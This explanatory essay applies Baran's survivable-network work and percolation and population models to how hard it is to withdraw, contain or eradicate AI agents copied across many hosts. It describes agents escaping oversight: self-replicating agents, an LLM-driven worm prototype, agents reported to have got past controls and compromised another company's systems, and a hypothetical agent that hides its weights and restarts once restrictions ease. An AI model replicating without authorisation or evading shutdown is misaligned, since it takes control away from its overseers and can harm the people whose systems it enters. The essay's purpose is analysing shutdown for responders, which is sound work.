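# Baran's survivable networks and the shutdown of AI agents spread across many hosts

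## The question and the parts of a distributed AI agent

A distributed network is a communications network without a centre. Each station connects to several neighbours, and a message can take any route that still works. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked out the idea for the US Air Force in the early 1960s. He showed that such a network could lose a large share of its stations in an attack while most of the surviving stations stayed in contact. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act over many steps using tools, for example to run commands or send email. Many copies of one agent can run at once, on computers in many places.

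A network that can survive the loss of stations is hard to destroy. Is an AI agent that runs on many computers equally hard to stop?

Some recent statements come close to answering yes. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many of them, and "there's no single plug to pull." In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves between household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* gave smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes as examples, and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quoted the company as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down." In *Researchers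 Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the journalist Frank Landymore quoted a stronger warning, that the point is fast approaching "where no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI."

"Challenging" and "no one would be able to" are very different claims. Which one is right depends on what the copies need to run, who controls those things, and what "shut down" means, not just on the number of computers.

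### Nodes, links and hosts

A network consists of nodes and links. A node is a station, such as a telephone exchange or a computer, and a link is a connection between two nodes, such as a cable or a radio channel. If four branch offices each have one telephone line to a head office, they form a star network with five nodes and four links. If the head office burns down, the branches are intact but cannot call one another. With extra lines between neighbouring branches, calls can still travel through other branches. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared stars with grids that have such extra links, because he wanted several hundred stations to be able to communicate after an enemy attack.

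A host is a computer on which a copy of an agent runs. It may be a laptop or a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. A hosting company can run many virtual machines on one physical machine and rent them out separately, so a hundred hosts can all be in one building and belong to one company. When Baran calculated the effect of an attack, he assumed that the stations were far enough apart that one weapon would rarely destroy two, but hosts are not guaranteed to be separated in this way.

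Applying Baran's work to AI agents also requires care because he wrote about communications. His stations existed to exchange messages, so his measure counted a small group of stations as ineffective if it survived the attack but lost contact with the largest group. A copy of an agent may be able to do its job without contact with any other copy. Or it may become useless as soon as it loses contact with one company's servers, even if it can still reach many other copies. Baran's calculations also only remove stations, whereas software can copy itself.

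The comparison therefore has to be tested one part at a time: what counts as survival, how many copies someone must remove, how fast they return, what they all depend on, how a stop order reaches them, and what cutting the links would do. Each of these questions depends on what a copy is.

### What one copy consists of

A running copy needs six things. The first is a set of weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Training produces this file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

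Around the model sits the harness, the program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe its work as a loop. The model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop starts again. (They keep the word "harness" for the software that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold"; many engineers use "harness" for both.)

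An agent also has instructions and memory, which are usually just text. OpenClaw, a free agent program that people install on their own machines, keeps them in ordinary text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs several such agents, describes one file, SOUL.md, that sets out the agent's personality, values and communication style. The agent loads it at the start of every session. Other files hold working rules and notes on what the agent has done.

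A copy also needs a host and credentials, which are the passwords, access keys and payment details that let it use an email account, rent a server or call a model. It also needs inference, which means running the model to produce output. For capable models, this takes one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

Some copies of the agent include the model's weights and run inference on their own host. Others hold only the harness and the text files, and send each request over the internet to a model that a provider runs in its own data centre.

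The files that make an agent distinct are much smaller than the weights, the learned numbers that make up its model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on agents that spread by copying their text files, puts the distinct files of one OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the harness is free to download. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, or 20 million times as much. The essay assumes a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second. At that speed, the 50 kilobytes take a twenty-fifth of a second and the terabyte takes about nine days. A model with 27 billion weights, stored the same way, takes up 54 gigabytes and needs half a day. Running the weights also requires GPUs with enough memory to hold them, while a copy of the agent that calls a provider's model can run on the cheapest rented server.

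*Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example of the light sort of copying. Alice tells her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her credentials to create a virtual server. It connects to the server, downloads OpenClaw from the public site, copies its own text files across and starts the program. Two copies now run with the same personality and aims.

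Of the six parts, only the text moved from the old host to the new one. The harness came from a public website, and Alice's account provided the new host and the right to use it. If both copies call the same provider, the weights have not moved. This makes BobClaw very easy to copy but dependent on several outside parties, any of whom might refuse. A copy with its own weights and its own GPU is slow to move, but it can keep running without any provider's permission.

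A copy can also change from one kind to the other. The same text files work with different models, so an agent that loses one provider can switch to another, or to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The agent may become much less capable when it switches.

### Who runs the copies

Two agents can be alike in all six parts and still differ in how hard they are to stop, because different people control them.

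In an operator-run deployment, one organisation controls or pays for the infrastructure on which all the copies run. Reid and colleagues give the example of an internal pipeline for processing claims. An insurer might spread such a system over a hundred hosts in three data centres so that it keeps working when one centre loses power. The insurer has the list of hosts and the administrator's password, and it pays the monthly bill. It can therefore reach every copy without asking anyone, even though the system looks distributed to an outsider.

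OpenClaw is the obvious example of a user-hosted deployment, in which many independent owners install copies on their own machines. Each owner picks the host, the model and the permissions. The developers can publish a new version, or stop publishing, but they do not control their users' computers. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that the public code already had 51,000 forks, which are duplicates that other people can keep and change. Each installed copy has an owner who can turn it off, but no single person can turn off all of them.

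An uncontrolled deployment consists of copies that run without the authorisation of any responsible person or organisation. The clearest example is a laboratory prototype that would become one if released on the open internet. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow built a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, with a language model inside it. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, the worm uses AI models to break into computers, then uses the GPUs it finds there to run inference and work out how to infect more. It carries open weights, so it can act without going through a model provider. The prototype stayed under the researchers' authority. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that they ran every experiment inside isolated virtual machines and put the barriers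 outside those machines because the agent could tamper with any safeguard inside.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a release could happen. A person, perhaps a criminal or someone working for a state, might release a self-copying agent on purpose, or an agent might copy itself on its own initiative. In the first case there is somebody to find and arrest, though an arrest does not by itself stop the copies.

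A deployment can behave badly without being uncontrolled in this sense. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, got past their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had started the agents itself in a test, so there was an operator to contact.

A deployment can also move from one category to another without any change to its code. BobClaw's second copy starts as user-hosted, because Alice asked for it and can delete the server. If she forgets about it and it finds its own way to pay for hosting, nobody is responsible for it any longer.

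### Withdrawal, containment and eradication

"Shutting down" an agent can mean at least three things, and people who argue about whether shutdown is possible often mean different ones.

In a withdrawal, an operator or publisher ends a deployment by its own means, for instance by sending a stop order or revoking credentials. AI companies are now building kill switches for this. An uncontrolled deployment has no responsible operator to withdraw it, which leaves the other two.

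Containment means stopping the copies from spreading or coordinating, though some may still run. The term comes from computer security. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as "preventing the expansion of an incident".

Eradication means removing every copy and every stored means of restarting one. NIST describes it as getting rid of "persistence mechanisms and entry points". A persistence mechanism is anything that brings a program back after a reboot or a deletion, and an entry point is the way it got in. Eradication therefore includes deleting the malicious software, disabling the accounts it used and closing the security flaws it exploited.

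Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies the distinction to AI systems that have escaped human control. He argues that an AI system may survive containment and that this is acceptable for a time, but if the authorities lift the restrictions before they have removed it, they are back roughly where they started. As an example of how this could happen, he imagines an agent that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are easing, the program restarts the agent. The scenario is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher concedes that a model scattered in this way might run very slowly. Still, it shows why a count of running copies can mislead, because the agent has no running copies until the program restarts it.

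A smaller example shows how the three differ. Suppose 100 copies of a company's agent are running. The company runs 70 on its own cloud account. Customers have installed another 20 on their own machines, and these call the company's model with keys the company issued. Somebody has altered the last 10, which run on strangers' computers with downloaded weights and keep trying to reach new hosts.

On Monday the company switches off its servers and cancels the keys, and ninety copies stop working. The withdrawal succeeds completely, since the company has ended everything it could. But the ten altered copies never needed a key, and they keep spreading.

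On Tuesday the internet providers block all traffic to and from every computer that the altered copies have reached. By luck, there are still only ten copies. All ten are running but cannot move to other computers, so the responders have contained the copies but have not eradicated any.

On Wednesday technicians wipe the ten computers, leaving no copies running. The providers lift the block on Thursday. On Friday one of the owners restores their computer from a backup made before the wipe to recover lost family photographs. This also restores the agent's files, and the program starts when the computer does.

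## Baran's network and the point at which it breaks

### What Baran set out to do

When Baran joined RAND in 1959, the commanders of US nuclear forces relied on short-wave radio and the national telephone system. A nuclear attack would probably have disabled both, as Baran recalled in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching* (2002). Hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific had shown that an explosion at high altitude could disrupt long-distance short-wave radio for several hours. RAND's simulations showed that an attack on American missiles and bombers would also stop long-distance telephone service, even if the attackers did not target the telephone network. Most of the telephone equipment would survive, but calls passed through a few switching centres, and without those the rest could not connect a call.

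Baran thought that this weakness made an accidental war more likely. A government that expects to lose contact with its missiles has a reason to launch them at the first warning of an attack, which may be false. A government that could still send orders after an attack could wait. The orders were short, and *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990) records his examples of permission to fire and an instruction to hold fire. Baran also wanted governments to be able to offer or accept a surrender, and he thought the United States would be safer still if the Soviet Union had such a network too. RAND published the eleven main reports openly, partly for that reason.

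Willis Ware, who headed the RAND department where Baran worked, gave a narrower account of the motive. In *Some ARPANET History*, Ware (1999) traced the project to the Air Force, which had told RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, that its command communications would not survive a major nuclear attack. Collbohm thought of using ordinary AM radio stations as a back-up and passed the problem to Baran. In another message, quoted in Bellovin's *Nuclear survivability* (2005), Ware wrote that the aim was a minimal one-way system "to get out the go-code", not one that could fully support the forces in peace and war. Bellovin compared this with a 1960 paper in which Baran hoped to help the survivors of a war "reconstruct the economy swiftly".

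The two accounts mostly describe different stages of the work. Baran's first proposal, in 1960, was close to what Ware described. AM stations would relay a single channel of teletype text across the country. Baran presented it to the military commands, and the generals objected that they needed far more than one channel. He then designed a network with so much capacity that nobody could make this complaint again. The 1964 reports describe that larger network, which was to carry voice and data as well as launch orders. Ware's account therefore fits the origin of the project better than it fits the design that made Baran famous.

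The Defense Department agency ARPA funded the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, so that researchers could share computers. Ware recalled that they hoped to use distant supercomputers without buying their own. A popular story instead traces the network to the same fear of nuclear war. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers*, an essay on the writing of internet history, cites as an example a widely copied account by the novelist Bruce Sterling, which opens with RAND wondering how the authorities could communicate after a nuclear war. In a 2001 interview with Wired, Baran agreed that this story was wrong. He explained that Robert Taylor of ARPA had several terminals, each tied to a different machine, and wanted one terminal that could reach all the machines.

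Baran's ideas reached the ARPANET through its manager, Larry Roberts, who read the RAND reports and recruited Baran as an adviser in 1967. By then Donald Davies, a British researcher, had independently invented the same technique and named it packet switching. The network cuts a message into small blocks and routes each one separately to the destination. Packet switching at RAND came out of the Cold War, although the ARPANET did not.

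Nobody built Baran's high-capacity network. A review for the Air Force recommended it in about 1966, but the Defense Department assigned the job to an agency that Baran considered incapable of it. He and Frank Eldridge, a friend in the department, agreed that it was better to build nothing than to botch the network. The Air Force did build an experimental version of the radio scheme in the north-eastern United States. Its only real test was the great blackout of 1965, when, according to Baran, it "was said to have worked well". The case for the high-capacity network rests on calculation and simulation, not on the internet's record, because the internet is a different network.

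### Network shapes and a measure of survival

Baran divided networks into three shapes. A centralised network is a single star. A decentralised network is several stars linked at their centres. A distributed network has no centre. *On Distributed Communications V* (Baran, 1964) describes these as zones on a spectrum with fuzzy boundaries.

The American telephone system was decentralised. Suppose 300 towns each have one line to one of ten regional exchanges, and the exchanges are linked in a ring. An accident at a random station will probably hit a town and cut off nobody else. But an enemy who destroys the ten exchanges cuts off all 300 towns.

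Baran compared distributed networks by their redundancy level, a measure of how many spare links they had. The smallest number of links that can connect a set of stations is one fewer than the number of stations. A network with this minimum has a redundancy level of one. It has no spare links, so losing any station that is not at an end splits it. A network with twice the minimum has a redundancy level of two.

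Baran's main test network had 324 stations in 18 rows of 18. Connecting 324 stations takes at least 323 links. Linking each station to those above, below, left and right of it takes 612 links, 1.9 times the minimum. The ratio is below two only because stations at the edge have fewer neighbours, and it approaches two as the grid grows. Every link has two ends, so the number of links that meet at a station is twice the redundancy level: four at level two, six at level three and eight at level four. Baran reached the higher levels by adding diagonal links to the grid.

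He then measured survival as the percentage of the original stations that escape destruction and can still reach the largest connected group. If an attack on a network of 100 stations destroys 20 and splits the other 80 into groups of 50, 20 and 10, the network scores 50 per cent. The 30 stations in the smaller groups count as lost, although they still work.

This is a sensible way to score a command network, because a commander who cannot reach the missiles is of no use. But if AI agents can work alone, many copies can still be running when the score is low.

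### The simulated attacks

Baran gave every station in the 18 by 18 array the same probability of destruction, then varied that probability from zero to one and repeated the test at different redundancy levels. The best possible score is the share of stations that escape destruction, so if an attack destroys half of them, no arrangement of links can score more than 50 per cent. Baran wanted to know how far each network fell below this maximum, because the difference is the share of stations that survived the attack but lost contact.

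At a redundancy level of about three, the gap was negligible even under very heavy attack. Baran told O'Neill that this was "a most fortunate finding", because it made survival affordable. A planner would have to buy three or four times the minimum number of links rather than fifty times, and adding more would bring little benefit. For a network that faced only ordinary breakdowns, he thought a level of 1.5 would be more than enough.

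The simulations also showed sharp break-points. As the attack grew heavier, a network's score stayed close to the ceiling until the damage reached a certain level, then fell rapidly.

Next, Baran kept all the stations working and let the links fail. Links that were out of action about half the time did the network little harm. When he also destroyed 40 per cent of the stations, a network of unreliable links still performed almost as well as one with perfect links. He then ran 100 trials at a redundancy level of three, with 20 per cent of stations and 35 per cent of links out of action, to see how much the outcome varied from one attack to the next. These results meant that the Air Force could use cheap links, such as low-power microwave relays on short towers, and rely on having many of them.

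Baran concluded that the worst case to plan for was an attack that gives every station an equal chance of destruction. He also considered a more selective raid, which tries to cut the network in two by destroying every link that crosses a chosen line. For a line that 32 links cross, he calculated that an enemy would need 288 weapons, each with a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, to have more than a 90 per cent chance of success. With nine weapons aimed at each link, a link survives with a probability of one half to the ninth power, or 1 in 512, so the chance that all 32 are destroyed is about 94 per cent. Even a successful raid would leave almost half of the original stations connected in the larger part, and the raid would fail if the enemy's map were missing just one of the 32 links. Baran's conclusion was reasonable for a grid, in which no station matters much more than another.

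All these scores depend on a strong assumption, which Baran called perfect switching, that messages between two stations will get through if any route between them survives. Telephone engineers normally provided redundancy by choosing a few separate routes in advance. When Baran simulated this with three separate routes for each pair of stations, the network lost much of its ability to communicate even when its parts were only slightly unreliable.

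Suppose each of three routes passes through ten intermediate stations, and each station has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. A route survives only if all ten of its stations do, so its chance of surviving is about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one of the three routes survives is about 72 per cent. If each station's chance falls to 60 per cent, the chance that any of the three routes survives is less than 2 per cent. Many other routes through the grid may still exist, but the equipment will not use them.

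For the same reason, a map of a network can be misleading. In his fifth volume, Baran described an existing military-style "spider web" of lines that looked like a dense grid on paper. But at many crossings the equipment could not pass a message from one line to the other, so the network was closer to several sparse networks laid on top of one another. The number of links in a network matters less than whether its stations can use them when the usual route is gone.

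### Hot-potato routing

Perfect switching would be easy to arrange if one control centre knew the state of every link, but an enemy would then attack the control centre. Baran therefore needed a method that each station could follow by itself, using only what it could observe about its own links. Under his method, the network cut messages into blocks of 1,024 bits. Each block carried the address of its sender, the address of its destination and a counter called the handover number. The procedure had five steps:

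1. The first station sets the block's handover number to zero.
2. Each station that passes the block on adds one to the number, which therefore records how many steps the block has taken.
3. Each station keeps a table with a row for every other station and a column for each of its own links. If a block from station E arrives on link 1 with a handover number of 7, the station enters 7 in row E under link 1. Seven steps is now its estimate of the distance to E in that direction.
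4. When the station has a block to send to E, it looks along row E and picks the link with the lowest number.
5. If that link is busy or destroyed, the station does not wait. It sends the block at once on the link with the next lowest number.

Baran compared the block to a hot potato, which people toss to a neighbour as soon as they catch it. The method uses traffic from E to estimate the best way back to E, so it assumes that links work about equally well in both directions. A new network also benefits from some dummy traffic, because a station has no information about a direction until blocks arrive from it.

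If each station simply kept the lowest number it had ever seen, the table would soon be wrong. Suppose that a link breaks several steps away on the route to E. The station's own link 1 still works, and the old entry of 7 would keep drawing traffic towards the break. Stations therefore have to forget as well as learn. When a new block arrives, the station moves the old entry part of the way towards the new measurement:

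new entry = old entry + K × (measured number − old entry)

K is a constant that sets how quickly the station reacts. Boehm and Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications II*, tried values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If K is 0.6 and blocks from E reach link 1 by a 15-step detour after the break, the first block raises the entry for link 1 from 7 to 11.8, the second to about 13.7 and the third to about 14.5. If the entry for link 2 is 9, the station switches to link 2 after the first block. Baran proposed one constant for increases and another for decreases, so that designers could adjust the responses to damage and to repairs separately.

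Sharla Boehm, a programmer at RAND, tested the scheme by simulating 49 stations arranged in seven rows of seven. An IBM 7090 computer took about nine minutes to simulate one second of the network's operation. Each station started with a blank table, and the network had no map or controller. Baran reported that within half a second of simulated time the stations had located one another and were routing traffic efficiently. The summary of his report with Boehm puts the time at about one second.

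The simulation also exposed faults. Under some conditions, two stations passed a message back and forth until the programmers changed the rules. Other messages wandered until they exceeded the maximum handover number and the program deleted them. J. W. Smith solved this problem in a later simulation. The network could carry about half of its theoretical capacity before routes became much longer. Baran later recalled that when the simulation instantly destroyed half of the network, the rest was routing traffic effectively again in less than a second.

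A routing method can make a network work as well as its surviving stations and links allow, but it cannot reconnect two groups of stations that have no link between them. Past a break-point, the network has split into such groups.

### Why a network breaks suddenly

Baran found his break-points by simulation. Percolation theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with connected groups in randomly damaged networks, explains them.

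Suppose each node in a very large square grid has the same probability of surviving, independently of the others. Light losses leave scattered holes, and almost every survivor belongs to one huge connected group. As losses increase, the holes merge, until at a critical level they join up across the whole grid and split the huge group into many small ones. The largest group holds a roughly fixed share of the nodes below this level, however big the grid is, but above it that share shrinks towards zero as the grid grows.

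The change is sudden because, just before it, large regions of the grid depend on a handful of nodes that connect them. Losing one of these nodes can separate hundreds of working nodes from the largest group, and Baran's measure then counts all of them as lost. The score therefore drops much faster than the number of working nodes.

Mathematicians have calculated the thresholds for the grids that correspond to Baran's redundancy levels. The thresholds in the table's third column apply when every link works, and those in the fourth apply when every node works.

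| Redundancy level | Neighbours of each node | Loss of nodes at which the grid breaks up | Loss of links at which the grid breaks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 8 | 59% | 75% |

These values hold for very large grids. In an array of 324 nodes, the fall is less abrupt because chance has a larger effect, but it happens at about the same level of damage.

The table explains Baran's advice. An attack that destroys 40 per cent of the nodes brings a level-two grid, with four neighbours per node, close to collapse. A level-three grid, with six neighbours per node, has a margin of ten percentage points. If links are down half the time, a level-two grid is exactly at its threshold, while a level-three grid could lose many more links. A level of about three is therefore enough against damage of this size, but a level of two is risky.

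It also shows that a redundancy level of three is not always enough, because an attack that destroys 60 per cent of the nodes breaks up all three grids. In his interview with Wired, Baran said that a network with a redundancy level of about three would still work after the enemy had destroyed "50, 60, 70 percent" of the targets. That overstates how much damage a large grid with six neighbours per node can survive, since it breaks up at 50 per cent. Baran was speaking forty years after the work. In his 1964 report he did not go so far, and recommended choosing the redundancy level to suit the attack that the planner expects.

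If the network consists of AI agents, the people trying to shut it down are in the position of Baran's enemy. Suppose 10,000 copies run on hosts that form a square grid, and each copy can exchange messages only with its four neighbours. If responders disable half the hosts at random, they have gone well past the break-point, and the remaining copies can no longer coordinate across the whole grid. This may be a real gain for containment, but 5,000 copies are still running, so the responders are only halfway to eradication.

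### Random failures and attacks on hubs

Every station in Baran's grid has about the same number of links. In many other networks, most nodes have few links, while a small number of hubs have many. Such a network can withstand far more random damage than a grid, but it may be much easier to break on purpose.

Cohen and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to Random Breakdowns*, used a formula for the share of nodes that must fail at random before a network breaks up:

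f_c = 1 − 1/(k2/k1 − 1)

Here f_c is the critical share of nodes, k1 is the average number of links per node, and k2 is the average of the squares of those numbers. Because of the squaring, a few nodes with many links raise k2 much more than they raise k1.

The formula comes from counting the onward links of a node reached by following a random link. A node with twelve links is six times as likely to be reached this way as a node with two, because it has six times as many link ends, so the node reached has k2/k1 links on average. One of these is the link used to arrive, which leaves k2/k1 − 1 that lead onwards. If a share f of the nodes has failed, only a share 1 − f of these onward links leads to a working node. A connected group can keep growing as long as each step leads, on average, to more than one new working node. The network therefore breaks up when (1 − f) × (k2/k1 − 1) falls to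 one, and solving this for f gives the formula.

Suppose a network of 1,000 nodes has 900 nodes with two links each and 100 hubs with twelve links each. The average number of links is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, so k1 is 3. The average of the squares is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 144, so k2 is 18. Then k2/k1 is 6, and f_c is 1 − 1/(6 − 1), or 80 per cent. Random failures must remove about 800 nodes to break up this network.

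If the same 1,500 links are shared out evenly, every node has three, so k1 is 3, k2 is 9 and f_c is 50 per cent. With the same number of links, the hubs therefore raise the tolerance for random failure from 50 to 80 per cent.

An attacker who knows which nodes are the hubs can remove just those hundred. The hubs hold 1,200 of the 3,000 link ends, so each link of an ordinary node has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a hub and being lost. Each surviving link leads to an ordinary node with only one other link, which has a 60 per cent chance of having survived. Each step therefore leads to 0.6 new nodes on average, which is less than one, so the groups cannot grow. A typical surviving node is in a group of about four. The attacker has broken up the network by removing 10 per cent of its nodes, whereas random failure had to remove 80 per cent.

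The formula assumes that links connect nodes at random, so it does not apply to Baran's grids, in which links connect near neighbours and many routes lead back to where they began. For a network with four links at every node, the formula gives a threshold of 67 per cent. A square grid has the same number of links per node but breaks up at 41 per cent, because the threshold also depends on which nodes the links connect.

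The best-known work on this contrast is *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* by Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000). They studied scale-free networks, in which the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k raised to a negative power. Nodes with very many links are therefore rare, but much more common than in a network with random links. Such a network can arise when new nodes join over time and tend to link to nodes that already have many links. They found that scale-free networks tolerate random errors unusually well but are "extremely vulnerable to attacks" on their most connected nodes. They gave the internet and the World Wide Web as examples.

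Albert and his co-authors also wrote that only scale-free networks show this tolerance of errors, and that redundancy in general does not provide it. Baran's results limit that claim, because his grids have no hubs and still tolerate the random loss of 40 per cent of their nodes. Unlike scale-free networks, however, they cannot go on absorbing random losses almost without limit. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, more carefully describes scale-free networks as more robust than random networks against random failures, but more vulnerable when an attacker picks out the most connected nodes.

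Cohen and colleagues used their formula to explain the extreme tolerance. In a scale-free network where the power is between −2 and −3, the largest hubs become so large as the network grows that k2 increases without limit, and f_c approaches 100 per cent. They took the power for the internet to be about −2.5 and calculated that more than 99 per cent of nodes would have to fail at random before the network broke up. In *Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack* (2001), they showed that the same kind of network breaks up when an attacker removes a small share of the nodes, starting with the best connected.

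This suggests that a small number of well-chosen attacks could break the internet. Doyle and colleagues (2005), in *The "Robust Yet Fragile" Nature of the Internet*, replied that its real structure is different. Routers, the machines that read the address on each packet and forward it, can handle only a limited amount of traffic in total, so engineers can give a router many slow connections or a few fast ones. The fast routers that carry long-distance traffic therefore have few links. Routers with very many links tend to be near the edge, where they collect traffic from large numbers of customers. Destroying one of these cuts off its customers but does not stop other traffic, which does not pass through it.

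Besides criticizing inaccurate data, Doyle and colleagues compared networks in which the nodes had exactly the same numbers of links but the links went to different places. Some of these networks depended on their best-connected nodes and others hardly did, so counting the links at each node is not enough to determine how vulnerable a network is. One also has to know what the nodes do and which traffic passes through them. A count of links per router also misses the internet's other concentrations, such as exchange points and undersea cables. Doyle and colleagues thought the more serious weaknesses were in the protocols, the common rules that all routers follow, because a fault or an abuse there can affect machines everywhere at once.

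The thresholds for random failure assume that each node fails independently of the others, so they leave out common causes of this kind. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) told planners to choose spare parts so that whatever causes the damage affects each one more or less independently. Adding parts at a steady rate can then reduce the risk of total failure exponentially.

Three links that each fail on one day in ten will all be down on one day in a thousand, if their failures are independent. A fourth link reduces this to one day in ten thousand. But if all the links run through one trench and fail only when a digger cuts through it, they will all be down on one day in ten, and a fourth link in the same trench does not help. Similarly, copies of an agent on a hundred hosts in different countries can all fail at once if they all call the same provider's model.

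## Removing every copy: the arithmetic of loss and regrowth

Baran counted working stations as lost if they had no contact with the largest connected group. This measure still suits some agents, such as those whose copies each do one part of a shared job. But copies that can work alone do not need the group, so eradicating them requires removing every one.

Baran hoped that future systems would make an enemy "pay the price of destroying n of n stations". His own network fell short, because it would stop working as a whole at its break-point, while many stations were still intact. An AI deployment whose copies can all work alone comes closer, because responders who attack it host by host have to reach every copy.

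### Salvo after salvo

An example in Baran's 1964 report shows how hard it is to destroy every station in a network. An enemy attacks 1,000 widely spaced stations with two salvos of 1,000 weapons, aiming one weapon at each station in each salvo. Each weapon has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. The first salvo destroys about 500 stations. In the second, about half of the weapons land on stations that are already gone, so the salvo destroys only about 250 more. About 250 stations survive.

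Baran stopped at two salvos, but the calculation is easy to continue. A station survives k salvos with probability 1/2^k, so the expected number of survivors among 1,000 stations is 1,000/2^k, and the chance that none is left is (1 − 1/2^k)^1000.

| Salvos | Expected survivors | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | practically zero |
| 5 | 31 | practically zero |
| 10 | 1 | 38% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 78% |
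| 15 | 0.03 | 97% |

After ten salvos, about one station survives on average, and there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one does. The enemy needs another five salvos to raise the chance of complete destruction to 97 per cent, and those five usually destroy at most two stations.

A million stations need 25 salvos for the same 97 per cent chance of destroying them all, only ten more than a thousand stations need. With 1,000 stations, an enemy who cannot tell which are destroyed has to fire at all of them in every salvo, which takes 15,000 weapons. An enemy who can skip the destroyed stations needs about 2,000 weapons, or two per station, but still about 15 salvos. Responders who record which hosts they have cleaned can likewise skip those hosts, at least among the ones they know about.

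### One action that stops many copies

This calculation assumes that each station has an even chance of surviving, independent of the others. The chance that a single salvo destroys all 1,000 stations is then one in 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Baran's case for redundancy needed this independence, and he could get much of it by spacing the stations out.

Copies of an agent that run far apart can still all fail from one cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If a flaw in the harness lets someone crash one copy remotely, it probably lets them crash every identical copy. A provider that revokes a shared key stops every copy that uses it. If the copies fetch updates from one address, whoever controls that address can send them a version that does nothing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that when copies pay their bills from one shared cryptocurrency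 wallet, a developer with access to it can hinder them all by withdrawing the funds.

An agent running on many hosts can still have a single off switch if every copy depends on the same thing. If a thousand identical copies need one key, whoever controls that key can shut them all down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once an agent starts replicating outside the infrastructure it came from, "there is no single off switch". This may be true of copies that carry their own weights and share nothing else that an outsider can reach.

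However, a common weakness may not cover every copy. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 copies use the same stolen key and the other 100 have different ones. Revoking the key removes 90 per cent of the copies at once, a reduction that would take between three and four of Baran's salvos. Revoking it again does nothing, because the surviving copies did not need it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this kind of selection to antimicrobial treatment, which can clear the susceptible germs while resistant strains survive and cause later infections. If the 100 survivors can copy themselves, the next thousand copies will not depend on that key.

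### Copies that replace themselves

Baran's stations could not rebuild themselves during an attack, but agents may be able to. The simplest way to include this regrowth is a birth-death model, which biologists use for populations. In this model, each copy produces new working copies at an average rate a and disappears at an average rate b. Copies behave independently and never run out of hosts.

Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event in the copy's life is either its removal, with probability b/(a + b), or the creation of a second copy, with probability a/(a + b). In the second case, both copies' lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

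q = b/(a + b) + (a/(a + b)) × q²

The solutions are 1 and b/a, and q is the smaller one. If a is no greater than b, q is 1 and extinction is certain. Otherwise, q is b/a. A population that starts with n copies dies out only if all n lines do, so its probability of extinction is then (b/a)^n, as *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) also finds.

Suppose that copying is 10 per cent faster than removal, so a is 1.1b. One copy then has a 91 per cent chance of dying out, ten copies have a 39 per cent chance of all dying out, and 100 copies have a chance of about 1 in 14,000. Early removal therefore matters a great deal even when responders are slightly slower than the copies, because they may still remove every copy by luck while there are only a few.

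In the model, a growing population can recover from a single large clean-up. If the average copy lasts a week and a stays at 1.1b, the population doubles about every seven weeks. If responders remove 99 per cent of 10,000 running copies in one day, the remaining 100 will grow back to 10,000 in about 46 weeks. If they instead increase the removal rate by 15 per cent, so that the average copy lasts six days rather than seven, extinction becomes certain, but takes about two and a half years on average from 10,000 copies. Doing both would cut that to about 45 weeks.

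Something like the one-day clean-up happened in 1992. The Michelangelo virus overwrote part of the hard disk of any infected computer that someone started on 6 March, and the press predicted that it would destroy the data on hundreds of thousands of machines, or even millions. Worried owners bought anti-virus software and checked their computers. In IBM's sample of several hundred thousand PCs, reports of viruses rose to record levels in the two weeks before 6 March because so many people were looking (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995, *Computer Viruses*). They found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports then fell for a few months and later rose again. White and colleagues had expected the rise, because the clean-up had reduced the number of infections but viruses could still spread.

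The Brain virus, by contrast, almost disappeared without any campaign against it. It spread when people started a PC from an infected diskette, and it did not infect hard disks. Once PCs had hard disks, people seldom started them from a diskette and kept working, so the virus had few chances to copy itself. IBM's researchers found it several times between 1988 and 1990, but only once in the next five years.

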